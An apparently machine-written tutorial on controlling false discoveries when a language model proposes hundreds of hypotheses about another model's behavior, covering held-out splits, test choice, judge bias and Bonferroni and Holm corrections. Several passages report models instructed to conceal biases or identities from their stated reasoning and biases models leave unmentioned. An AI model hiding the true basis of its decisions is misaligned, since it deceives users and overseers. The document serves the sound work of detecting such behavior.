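# Controlling false discoveries when a language model proposes hundreds of hypotheses about model behavior

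## Why hundreds of proposed hypotheses produce false findings

Automated behavioral auditing uses one language model to find out how another behaves. The proposer model reads outputs from the target model and writes short plain-language statements about it, such as "model B hedges more than model A on medical questions". Software then checks each statement against data and reports the ones that pass. Developers want this because every round of fine-tuning or editing can change a model in ways nobody planned, and a fixed benchmark measures only the behaviors its designers thought of.

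A behavioral hypothesis is a statement that a model's outputs can confirm or refute in this way. Proposers write hundreds of them, and testing that many produces false findings. A test that wrongly passes one false hypothesis in twenty may be good enough for a single question, but when run on 200 hypotheses, it lets through several false findings that look just like the true ones. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem and have had procedures for it since the early 1950s, but Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) still complained in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* that few researchers used them.

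### From outputs to findings

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a pipeline that follows the usual steps to compare a base model with a modified version of it. Both models answer the same prompts, which come from three public collections and fall into 200 groups: 135 of statements about personality and values, 50 of prompts meant to draw out stereotypes, and 15 of questions about common misconceptions. The researchers split the prompts in each group in two. For each group, the proposer typically receives 20 pairs of answers from the first part and writes one hypothesis about how the models differ, for a total of 200 hypotheses per modification.

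The second part of each group is held-out data, meaning prompts and outputs that the proposer did not see when it wrote the hypothesis. Another language model, the judge, receives the hypothesis and one held-out answer at a time, without being told which model wrote the answer. It gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answer fits the description of one model rather than the other. If the scores for the two models' answers differ by more than chance would readily produce, the hypothesis passes and goes into the report. Pope and colleagues also apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which corrects for the number of tests, before they count a hypothesis as passed.

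Each test starts from a null hypothesis, which states that the proposed behavior or difference is absent. For "model B hedges more than model A on medical questions", the null hypothesis is that B hedges on such questions no more often than A. A hypothesis can also concern a single model. In an example adapted from *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the hypothesis is that the target model goes over 100 words more than 20% of the time when asked to summarize a famous novel, and the null hypothesis is that it does so at most 20% of the time. The test measures how badly the data fit the null hypothesis. When the fit is bad enough, the procedure rejects the null hypothesis and reports the behavior as a discovery.

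### Patterns and examples

Both of those hypotheses describe patterns, because they predict what the model will tend to do on prompts that nobody has tried yet. Madras and colleagues distinguish patterns (failure modes) from striking examples (failure cases), and these statistical methods apply only to patterns. One transcript in which a model helps to forge a prescription is enough to establish that the model can do it, whether the auditor tried ten prompts or ten thousand before finding it. A claim that the model helps with forgery more often than its predecessor needs a sample of outputs from both models, and the number of other claims the auditor tried then matters a great deal.

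Much automated red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave, looks for individual cases of misbehavior. The risk in a hypothesis pipeline is that the proposer will generalize about the model from one memorable answer among the twenty.

### Early history

The practice grew out of a more general task, describing how two collections of text differ. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, gave GPT-3 five samples from each collection and had it complete a sentence about how the second collection differed from the first. They repeated this with different samples to get 60 candidate descriptions. A second model, the verifier, then checked each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, and the system output the five that best distinguished the collections. Because the system ranked the candidates without testing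 whether any described a real difference, it would output five descriptions even for two collections that did not differ.

A year later, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added p-values and split each collection into an exploration half for writing hypotheses and a validation half for checking them. Its 675 problems ranged from airline reviews to presidential speeches. Some compared text from two language models, which is effectively behavioral auditing.

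In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write evaluation questions in bulk. Their persona collection has 1,000 statements for each of 135 behaviors, such as agreeableness or willingness to defer to experts. The 135 groups in Pope and colleagues' pipeline come from this collection. Unlike the later systems, the collection uses a fixed list of behaviors, so the model writes questions for hypotheses that have already been chosen.

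### A batch of 200

Two quantities determine the result of testing a single hypothesis. One is the *p-value*, which the test computes from the data. If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value falls at or below any level *a* with probability at most *a*. Suppose the hedging hypothesis gets a p-value of 0.03. If B in fact hedged no more than A, a p-value that low would occur in at most 3% of repetitions. People often misread this as a 3% probability that the hypothesis is wrong.

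The other quantity is *power*, the probability that the procedure discovers a real behavior of a given size. If B hedges on 40% of medical questions and A on 30%, a test with 80% power for that difference will find it in four audits out of five. Power grows with the number of outputs and the size of the difference.

Suppose an auditor tests 200 hypotheses, of which 20 describe real behaviors and 180 do not. Each test is one-sided, so only a difference in the proposed direction counts, and the auditor uses a significance level of 0.05 with 80% power and no correction for multiple testing. On average, 16 of the real hypotheses and 9 of the false ones (5% of 180) pass, so 36% of the 25 reported findings are wrong. The 5% rate applies if the two models behave identically wherever a hypothesis is false; a false hypothesis passes less often if the true difference runs in the opposite direction.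 These false findings occur even when every test is valid and uses held-out data.

In *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, Colquhoun (2014) did the same calculation for 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 100 work, and got 45 false positives and 80 true ones, so again 36% of the positives were false. This percentage depends heavily on how many of the hypotheses are true.

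| Real hypotheses among the 200 | Real ones that pass | False ones that pass | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 5 | 6% |
| 20 | 16 | 9 | 36% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 9.9 | 86% |

The significance level and the power are the same in every row, so an auditor who knows only that each test ran at 0.05 cannot tell whether the findings are nearly all real or nearly all false. Lower power increases the share of false findings. Colquhoun considers 50% power common in published research, and at that power 20 real hypotheses yield 10 real findings, alongside 9 false ones.

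Nobody knows what share of the proposed hypotheses is true in a real audit. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, called Colquhoun's 10% "wholly unrealistic" for experimental science, but admitted that they had no better estimate. Their objection is fair, and it also applies to the 20 in 200, which is an assumption made for the arithmetic. The limited evidence suggests that the share varies widely between audits. On the persona prompts, Pope and colleagues found that about 108 of 135 hypotheses passed after correction when they compared a base model with a version trained on another model's reasoning traces. None of 135 passed when they compared a model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. Some of those 135 may describe real differences too small for the test to detect, but it would be rash to assume that half of them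 do.

### Error rates for the whole batch

To measure the errors in a batch, the auditor first has to choose the *family*, the set of tests over which to control an error rate. In the example, the family is all 200 tests, not just the 25 that passed. Those 25 produced *discoveries*, hypotheses that the procedure reports as supported because it rejected their null hypotheses.

The *false discovery proportion* (FDP) is the share of discoveries in one run that are false, and it counts as zero when there are no discoveries. If 9 of 25 discoveries are false, the FDP is 36%. An auditor can't compute it, because that requires knowing which hypotheses are real. The FDP also varies when the whole audit is repeated on new outputs. One run might produce 5 false discoveries and 17 real ones, an FDP of 23%, and the next run 13 false and 15 real, an FDP of 46%.

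The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP, meaning its average over endless repetitions of the audit. For the batch of 200, the FDR is about 35% if the tests are independent. This is slightly below 36% because 9 divided by 25 is a ratio of two averages, while the FDR is the average of a ratio. Benjamini and Hochberg, who formally defined the FDR, distinguished between the two.

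They would have preferred to control the false discovery proportion (FDP) in every run, but explained why no procedure can. If every null hypothesis in the family is true, a single rejection makes the FDP 100%. A guarantee that the FDR is at most 10% therefore describes how a procedure performs on average over many uses. A single audit report may contain 30% false findings, or none, without violating the guarantee.

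The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is the probability of at least one false discovery in the family. For 180 independent tests of false hypotheses at level 0.05, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁸⁰, which is above 99.99%. The FWER is stricter than the FDR because one false discovery among a hundred counts as a failure just as much as fifty do. The FDR cannot exceed the FWER, and the two are equal when every null hypothesis in the family is true. Bonferroni's correction limits the FWER, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the FDR.

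Colquhoun's article uses "false discovery rate" for interpreting a single test, not for controlling errors over a family of hypotheses. In *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, Colquhoun (2015) conceded that "false-positive rate" might have caused less confusion. Madras and colleagues used the family sense of FDR and measured averages of roughly 40% to 95% for auditing systems that rely on a model's own judgment and run no statistical test.

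### What changes when a language model writes the hypotheses

Human analysts have long tested too many hypotheses and reported the ones that worked, but a language model proposer differs partly because each hypothesis costs so little. Pope and colleagues spend about nine cents to write and test one, or about $18 for a batch of 200. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $1,500 to check 21 discoveries, or roughly $70 each. At $70 each, people think about which hypotheses deserve a test, and this filters out some weak ones. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argued that a finding is less likely to be true when researchers test more relationships and preselect them less. Cheap hypotheses encourage auditors to do both, which moves an audit toward the bottom row of the table.

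Bad hypotheses are also hard to spot by reading them. A person who has noticed no difference will usually say so, but Pope and colleagues' proposer is prompted to describe one, and it produced 135 descriptions for the Harry Potter comparison, as it did for the others. Zhong and colleagues found that many of the 60 candidates their 2023 system wrote for a problem had no validity, meaning they were true of the first collection no more often than of the second. The proposer in their 2022 system sometimes wrote hypotheses unrelated to the data, and sometimes, in their words, it "rants" about one particular text.

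Many proposals also restate other proposals. On airline reviews, the 2023 system output one description about the staff's "rude and unprofessional attitude" and another about staff who were rude and did not help. Rewordings make a list of findings look more varied than it is, and if one version passes by luck, the other is likely to pass too and seem to corroborate it. Properties that people choose by hand can overlap too. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) audited a model's mistakes on 160 table-lookup questions and confirmed six patterns, but five of them reflected the same fact, that the model did worse when the answer required a longer chain of lookups.

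The same audit shows how selection distorts the measured size of an effect. Repantis and colleagues chose their patterns on one half of the questions and measured them again on the other half. The three largest gaps in error rate all shrank, the top one from 67 percentage points to 48, and the three smallest all grew. Those six patterns overlap heavily, so they count as a single illustration. But we should expect this distortion whenever the same data are used both to select patterns and to measure them. The largest observed difference is usually a real difference plus some luck, so even a true discovery tends to be reported as stronger than it is.

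It is easy to lose track of how many hypotheses were tested. Zhong and colleagues reported that their 2023 system produced 3,296 discoveries, that they picked 21 by hand, partly because these were likely to reach a small p-value, and that 13 survived the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. A reader who saw only the 13 could not have inferred the earlier steps. In an audit, someone may rewrite the proposer's instructions, rerun it overnight and delete the uninteresting batch, leaving no record of how many hypotheses were tested. That number matters because if 25 hypotheses pass out of 30, most of them are probably real, whereas 25 out of 500 is the number to expect at level 0.05 when the two models do not differ at all.

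## Turning a sentence about behavior into a valid p-value

Bonferroni's correction and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure both take a list of p-values and select those small enough to report. Their guarantees hold only if the p-values are valid, as defined earlier, and no correction can repair invalid ones. If the test miscounts its data or the judge favors one model's style, an auditor who tests 200 hypotheses at a very strict threshold can still report more than a dozen false ones.

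### Fixing what the sentence means

"Model B hedges more than model A on medical questions" needs to be more specific before it can be tested. Medical questions include both exam questions for medical students and questions from worried parents, and a model could hedge on one kind and not the other. The p-value applies only to the collection of prompts the auditor samples from. Hedging needs a rule that a judge can apply to a single answer, such as whether the answer warns that its main recommendation may be wrong. Both models also need the same system prompt, sampling temperature and length limit.

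Different ways of testing the same idea can give different results. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for factors that sway a model's hiring, loan and admission decisions without appearing in its stated reasoning. Their hiring results include six versions of gender bias. Some swapped the pronouns in a résumé, others changed a first name from "Neil" to "Neila", and others added a phrase such as "male Director". For Claude Sonnet 4, four of the six counted as hidden biases, with estimated advantages for female candidates ranging from 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points. Some of that spread is sampling noise, but a reader who sees only "the model favors women" can't tell which manipulation produced the result.

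A hypothesis about a single model also needs a baseline rate. The earlier hypothesis was that the target model goes over 100 words more than 20% of the time when it summarizes a famous novel. Suppose it does so for 17 of 50 novels. The exact binomial test gives a p-value of 0.014, which is the probability of 17 or more long summaries if the true rate were 20%. With a baseline of 30%, the same count gives a p-value of 0.32, so an auditor who chooses the baseline after seeing the count can get either result.

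### Data the proposer has not seen

Suppose models A and B are identical and a proposer reads 20 pairs of their answers. It can compare them on perhaps 100 features, such as length, hedging, bullet points and apologies, and it writes a hypothesis about whichever differs most. For any one feature, the chance of a difference big enough for a p-value of 0.01 is about 1%. If the features are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 shows such a difference is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the auditor then tests the hypothesis on the same 20 pairs, a p-value of 0.01 or less will turn up in most audits instead of one in a hundred. Dividing the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses doesn't correct for this, because the proposer wrote only one hypothesis and didn't record how many features it compared.

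Held-out outputs solve this because they played no part in the choice of hypothesis, so luck in the first 20 pairs does not carry over to them. Arcuschin and colleagues add another safeguard by showing their proposer 30 résumés or applications but none of the target model's decisions. Held-out data stop being a fair test once a proposer uses the test results to write more hypotheses, because it is again choosing hypotheses to fit the data.

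The split has to keep all answers to a prompt in the same half. Suppose B has a cautious stock answer about mixing ibuprofen with blood-pressure pills. The auditor samples that prompt 20 times and divides the answers at random. Ten copies of the stock answer go to the proposer, which writes that B hedges on medical questions. The other ten go into the test and appear to confirm it. Pope and colleagues avoid this by putting all answers to one prompt in the same half. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which audits the confidence scores attached to models' answers, does the same.

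Paraphrases can leak in the same way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that misbehave broadly after narrow fine-tuning, groups each evaluation question with its paraphrases before computing most of its statistics. In one set of prompts, this reduces 195 entries to 75 distinct questions.

Pope and colleagues hide from the judge which model wrote each answer. This stops the judge from favoring a model by name, but the judge may still be able to identify the model from the length or style of its answers.

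### Choosing the test

The right test depends on what the judge produces and on whether both models answered the same prompts.

| Data | Test | What the test uses |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no for one model, with a baseline rate | Exact binomial | The number of "yes" outputs |
| Yes/no for two models on the same prompts | McNemar | The prompts on which the two models differ |
| Scores for two models on separate prompts | Mann-Whitney | How often one model's score exceeds the other's |
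| Scores for two models on the same prompts | Wilcoxon signed-rank | The score difference on each prompt |
| Anything else | Permutation | The result after reshuffling the model labels |

Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test, which is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose models A and B each answer the same 40 medical questions once, and the judge marks each answer as hedged or not.

| | A hedges | A does not hedge |
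|---|---|---|
| **B hedges** | 8 | 9 |
| **B does not hedge** | 1 | 22 |

The models agree on 30 questions, so those questions don't help show which model hedges more. On the other 10, B alone hedges nine times and A alone once. If the two models were equally prone to hedge, each of these 10 questions would be like a fair coin toss, with heads meaning that B alone hedges. Ten tosses have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences. Ten of those have exactly nine heads and one has ten, so the one-sided p-value is 11/1,024, or 0.011.

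Ignoring the pairing would waste information. B hedged on 17 of 40 questions and A on 9 of 40. If they had answered separate sets of questions, a standard comparison of the two rates would give a p-value of about 0.028. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain from pairing "free" because it requires no extra model calls. The gain arises because two models tend to do well or badly on the same questions.

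Small samples limit what a test can find. With the 10 disagreements in this example, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,024, or about 0.001. Bonferroni's correction for 200 hypotheses requires a p-value of at most 0.05/200 = 0.00025, which takes at least 12 disagreements, even if all go in the same direction. For small samples, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and here gives 6/1,024, or about 0.006. Mid-p has more power than the exact test but, unlike the exact test, can slightly exceed the stated false positive rate.

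When the judge gives scores, Pope and colleagues use the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every score for one model with every score for the other. The share of comparisons that the first model wins, with ties counting half, is the AUC (area under the curve). An AUC of 0.5 means the scores do not separate the models, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate them perfectly. The test uses only the order of the scores, so it remains valid even if the judge bunches its ratings between 70 and 80. If both models answered the same prompts, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test usually has more power because it uses the difference between the models' scores on each prompt.

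Some hypotheses, such as "B's answers are more varied in meaning", fit none of these tests. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, handle such cases with a permutation test. They sample outputs under two conditions and measure how much the two sets differ, then shuffle the condition labels many times and measure the difference after each shuffle. If the condition has no effect, the real labeling is equivalent to a random shuffle, so it should rarely produce an extreme value. With *B* shuffles, of which *c* give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + *c*)/(1 + *B*). Reaching 0.00025 requires at least 3,999 shuffles, but they reuse the outputs already collected and take almost no compute.

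The shuffling is valid only if the outputs are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that any rearrangement of them is equally likely. That assumption is reasonable for Rauba and colleagues, who sample repeatedly from a single prompt. When an audit covers many prompts and both models answer each one, the auditor should swap the two models' labels for a whole prompt at a time.

### Twenty answers to one prompt

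Auditors often sample each prompt many times, because good prompts are harder to get than answers. Suppose an auditor has 400 answers from one model, 20 to each of 20 prompts, and wants to know whether the model hedges more often than some baseline rate. Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, because the model hedges nearly every time on some prompts and almost never on others. Say the correlation between two answers to the same prompt is 0.3.

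If the 20 answers to a prompt were independent, the variance of their total would be 20 times the variance of one answer. A correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 times that single-answer variance for each of the 20 × 19 ordered pairs, or 114 times in all. The variance of the total is therefore 134 times that of one answer, which is 6.7 times what independence would give. Statisticians call this ratio the design effect, and for *m* answers per prompt with correlation *ρ* it equals 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Dividing the 400 answers by 6.7 gives an effective sample size of about 60.

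A test that treats the 400 answers as independent underestimates the standard error by a factor of √6.7, or about 2.59. At the 5% level, a one-sided version of this test rejects when the result is more than 1.645 estimated standard errors above the baseline, which is only 1.645/2.59 = 0.64 true standard errors. Chance alone produces a result that high 26% of the time.

A stricter threshold doesn't fix the test. At 0.00025, the cut-off is 3.48 of the standard errors the test assumes but only 1.34 of the real ones, and results exceed that by chance about 9% of the time. If every test had this flaw and every true rate sat exactly at its baseline, about 16 of the 180 false hypotheses in the earlier batch would pass. With valid p-values, Bonferroni's correction would let about one through in every 22 such audits. The flaw inflates the false positive rate roughly 360-fold at this threshold, compared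 with fivefold at 5%, so miscounting the data does the most harm in audits that correct most carefully for the number of tests.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked each of four models the same 120 questions five times (for example, who is the best real estate agent in Warsaw) and recorded whether each answer named a person. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers provided about as much information as 407 independent ones.

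The simplest remedy is to average the 20 answers to each prompt and run the test on the 20 averages. Miller recommends this and warns that pooling all the answers violates the assumption of independence. A related method keeps the individual answers but computes a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation within groups. When Miller applied it to a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large as the naive one.

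Clustered standard errors, however, are reliable only with many groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, puts the usual minimum at about 50 and warns that a nominal 5% test has a false positive rate of 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 groups. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) has only 20 items, so it relies mainly on a Wilcoxon test paired by item.

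More answers to the same 20 prompts would barely help. At a correlation of 0.3, unlimited answers to one prompt provide only as much information as 1/0.3 = 3.3 independent answers, so 20 prompts can never yield the equivalent of more than 67. Answering 400 unrelated prompts once each would yield 400. But *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found that similar prompts within widely used benchmarks are also correlated, so even a count of distinct prompts can overstate the effective sample size.

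Correlation affects comparisons between two models less when both answer the same prompts. If a question about drug doses makes both models hedge, that shared tendency cancels in the difference between them. The correlation between these differences may be well below 0.3, but the auditor has to estimate it rather than assume it is zero.

### When the judge is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the judge labels each answer correctly. If it makes random mistakes at the same rate for both models, a comparison between them stays valid, because models that hedge equally often still have equal measured rates. However, the comparison loses power. Suppose B hedges on 40% of questions and A on 30%, and the judge gets 15% of labels wrong in each direction. The measured rates become 43% and 36%, so a 10-point difference shrinks to 7, and the auditor needs slightly more than twice as many answers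 to detect it.

Random mistakes are more dangerous when a hypothesis compares a single model with a baseline rate. If the model shows a behavior in 10% of its answers, the same judge reports it in 22%, because it wrongly flags 15% of the many answers that lack the behavior. With enough data, the false hypothesis that the rate exceeds 20% will pass the test.

Comparisons between models are unreliable when the judge's error rate depends on the model. Suppose A and B both hedge on 30% of questions, but B writes longer answers, and the judge tends to mistake long answers for hedged ones. It wrongly flags 5% of A's unhedged answers and 15% of B's, so the measured rates are 33.5% and 40.5%. With 1,150 independent answers per model, the false hypothesis that B hedges more has about an even chance of passing at the 0.00025 threshold. With 5,000, it is almost certain to pass, because more data makes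 the test more sensitive to the judge's bias.

Running the judge several times doesn't fix this either, since it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

Arawjo shows how convincing the resulting false finding can look. Two trained people had rated 860 essays by students learning English, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the four essay topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo then had six language models score the essays and averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the averaged scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human ratings (1 is perfect agreement), which conventionally counts as "substantial agreement". Yet a test on the averaged scores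 for all 860 essays found a difference between topics with p = 0.00019, small enough to survive Bonferroni's correction for 200 hypotheses. The models had mainly overrated the essays on one topic, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

Arawjo corrected the test with prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It combines the judge's scores for all the data with human labels for a random subset:

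corrected average = judge's average over all outputs + average of (human score − judge's score) over the labeled subset

The second term estimates the judge's bias, and the standard error includes the uncertainty in that estimate. With the 120 human-rated essays, the corrected p-value was 0.31. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random selections of the 120 essays, and the corrected test was significant in 5% of them, about the rate expected from a valid test at the 5% level when there is no difference.

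This is one dataset of student texts, but an audit comparing the scores of two models' outputs has the same structure. High agreement did little to prevent false positives in Arawjo's simulations. For ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when agreement was around 0.8 to 0.9 on several standard measures. Agreement measures mostly reflect how well the judge ranks individual texts, and a judge can do that well while consistently overrating one group.

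Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, found the problem across a much wider range of tasks. They had 18 models label texts for 37 social science tasks and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. When human labels showed no significant difference, the models' labels showed one about 26% to 33% of the time, depending on the model, and some of those false findings had very small p-values. The choice of judge and prompt also matters. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. An auditor who tries several judge prompts and keeps the one with the most findings exploits this, perhaps unknowingly.

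Both studies used judges much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and stronger judges probably make fewer mistakes. But GPT-4o, among the strongest models that Baumann and colleagues tested, had about the same false positive rate as the weakest Llama model, so a better judge won't necessarily solve the problem.

The correction takes a lot of human labeling. In the hedging example, 100 human labels per model would show that the judge overcounts A's hedges by about 3.5 points and B's by about 10.5. But the standard error of that correction is about 3.6 points, so the test would miss a real 5-point difference more often than it found one. Baumann and colleagues likewise found that corrections brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. For the essays, Arawjo estimated that 30 human ratings plus the models'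 scores were about as informative as 47 human ratings alone, which is a useful gain but far less than the full set would provide.

The human labels must come from a random sample of the test data, and the auditor can't use that sample to tune the judge. Each hypothesis needs its own labels because a judge may be biased on hedging but accurate on politeness. At Arawjo's recommended minimum of 30 per group, 200 comparisons of two models would take 12,000 labels. The auditor can reduce that number by screening all 200 hypotheses with the judge and having people label fresh outputs only for those that pass. The auditor then retests those hypotheses on the human labels and corrects for the number retested.

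### What a small p-value leaves open

A small p-value can accompany a small effect. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, with a p-value below one in a million over 2,500 applications. The report should give the effect size with a confidence interval so that readers can judge whether the difference matters.

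A small p-value doesn't confirm every part of a sentence. Suppose the proposer writes that B "hedges more on medical questions and refers readers to a doctor because it is unsure of the facts". A judge who scores how well each answer fits this description will separate the two models even if B only mentions doctors more often. The hypothesis then passes, and a reader believes three claims when the data support one. The auditor can test hedging and referrals as separate hypotheses, though this makes the family larger. Comparing outputs in this way can't show whether B behaves this way because it is unsure of the facts.

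The result also applies only to the kind of prompts tested. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a behavior could be concentrated in prompts that are rare in a test but common in use, so test results alone put no limit on how often users will encounter it. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were roughly three times as similar to each other as to the real queries.

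Pope and colleagues measured how well hypotheses validated on one group of prompts held up on other groups in the same collection. On the persona prompts, hypotheses about a model trained on another model's reasoning traces had an average AUC of 0.74 on the group that suggested them and 0.69 on the other groups. For a model with edited factual knowledge, the average fell from 0.63 to 0.57, losing almost half of its margin over chance. Part of each drop is probably due to selection, because the higher figure comes from the same data that decided which hypotheses passed. Most of these differences seem to extend beyond the prompts that revealed them, but in a weaker form. However, the other groups were also persona statements, which are very different from requests to fix code or explain a prescription.

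## Bonferroni and Holm: limiting the chance of any false finding

Once every hypothesis has a valid p-value, the auditor has to decide how small a p-value must be to count as a discovery. Under Bonferroni's correction, the simplest rule, the auditor reports a hypothesis only if its p-value is at most α/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α. With 200 hypotheses and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 0.00025 used earlier.

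The proof takes two lines. Suppose *m*₀ of the *m* null hypotheses are true. Each of them gets a p-value of α/*m* or less with probability at most α/*m*, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

P(at least one false discovery) ≤ *m*₀ × α/*m* ≤ α.

The step that adds up the probabilities, called the union bound, holds however the events are related, so Bonferroni's correction does not need independent tests. This suits language model audits, where hypotheses overlap in meaning and share prompts and a judge. If 200 hypotheses are all false and the tests are independent, the chance of any false finding is 1 − 0.99975²⁰⁰, or 4.9%, just under the 5% limit. When the tests overlap heavily, the chance can be far below 5%, and the threshold is then stricter than necessary.

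The same sum also limits the expected number of false discoveries, which is at most 0.05 per audit, or one in every 20 audits.

### Holm's step-down rule

In 1979 Sture Holm published a rule that gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and sometimes reports more findings. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/*m*, the second with α/(*m* − 1), and so on, up to α for the last. The auditor stops at the first p-value above its threshold and reports only the hypotheses before it. Here is the rule applied to five p-values at α = 0.05.

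| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Bonferroni | Holm threshold | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.01 | Report | 0.0100 | Report |
| 0.011 | 0.01 | – | 0.0125 | Report |
| 0.015 | 0.01 | – | 0.0167 | Report |
| 0.040 | 0.01 | – | 0.0250 | Stop |
| 0.045 | 0.01 | – | 0.0500 | – |

Bonferroni's correction reports one hypothesis and Holm's rule reports three. The last p-value is below 0.05, but Holm's procedure stops before reaching it. Holm's thresholds are never lower than Bonferroni's threshold of α/*m*, so Holm's rule reports every hypothesis that Bonferroni's correction does.

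When the rule first rejects a true null hypothesis, everything it has already rejected was a real behavior. There are at most *m* − *m*₀ of those, so the threshold at that point is at most α/*m*₀. A false discovery therefore requires one of the *m*₀ true nulls to have a p-value of α/*m*₀ or less. By the union bound, the chance of that is at most α, so the error rate stays under control.

Holm's rule would have changed one published result. In a side experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to answer political questions as a moderate or radical Democrat or Republican and to hide this identity in its reasoning. They made seven comparisons, and three p-values fell below Bonferroni's threshold of 0.05/7 = 0.0071. The fourth-smallest, for the radical Democrat, was 0.008. Holm's threshold for it is 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so it would have counted as significant.

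The gain from Holm's rule shrinks when *m* is large and few hypotheses are real. In the batch of 200 with 20 real behaviors, even after Holm's rule has found all 20, the threshold has risen only from 0.00025 to 0.05/180 = 0.00028, so a result has to lie 3.45 standard errors from zero instead of 3.48. Still, Holm's rule keeps the same limit on the chance of any false finding, so an auditor who has all the p-values at once has no reason to prefer Bonferroni's correction. Bonferroni's threshold is known in advance, however, which makes it easier to stop testing some hypotheses early.

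### A bias search that uses Bonferroni's correction

Arcuschin and colleagues needed such a threshold when they searched for unstated biases in hiring, loan and admission decisions. They used 1,336 résumés, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. For each task, software sorted the inputs into 10 clusters and took three from each. OpenAI's o3 read those 30 inputs and proposed attributes, or "concepts", that might sway a decision. It proposed 260 concepts for hiring, 256 for loans and 131 for admissions.

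For each concept, another model then rewrote the applications in two versions, such as one in formal and one in casual English. A judge discarded concepts whose rewrites changed something else that mattered. Résumé length failed this check because the longer résumés also listed more achievements. After this check and the merging of duplicates, 90 concepts remained for hiring, 152 for loans and 79 for admissions.

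Seven target models decided on both versions of each application, and McNemar's test compared the numbers of decisions that flipped in each direction. To find biases that a model does not mention, the researchers also used two verbalization filters. The first dropped a concept if more than 30% of the model's answers to the original applications cited it as a reason. The second applied the same limit to the pairs of rewritten applications on which the decision flipped.

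The surviving concepts were tested on 766 to 2,500 inputs each, with Bonferroni's correction at 0.05 for each combination of model and task. The search produced 52 findings, with differences in acceptance rate from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and an average of 3.4. A selection:

| Task | Model | Finding | Difference (points) | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Claude Sonnet 4 | Favors Black-sounding names | 3.7 | 1.9 to 5.4 |
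| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Favors Spanish speakers | 4.0 | 0.3 to 7.7 |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Favors ethnic minorities | 6.0 | 2.7 to 9.3 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Favors fluent English | 4.8 | 1.8 to 7.8 |
| Loans | GPT-4.1 | Favors women | 1.7 | −0.9 to 4.2 |
| Admissions | Gemma 3 12B | Disfavors white-sounding names | 5.8 | 2.4 to 9.2 |
| Admissions | QwQ-32B | Favors women | 6.0 | 2.3 to 9.8 |

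To check that the pipeline could find hidden biases, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favor certain loan applicants and conceal it. The pipeline found 34 of 40 such biases. But the instructions were to always approve one group and always reject the other, so this result is little evidence of how well the pipeline finds biases of three points. Five runs of the loan task on Gemma 3 12B with different random seeds are more informative. The pipeline found a gender bias in all five runs, but a bias toward ethnic minorities in only two. A concept's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the bias.

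### Spending the error rate in stages

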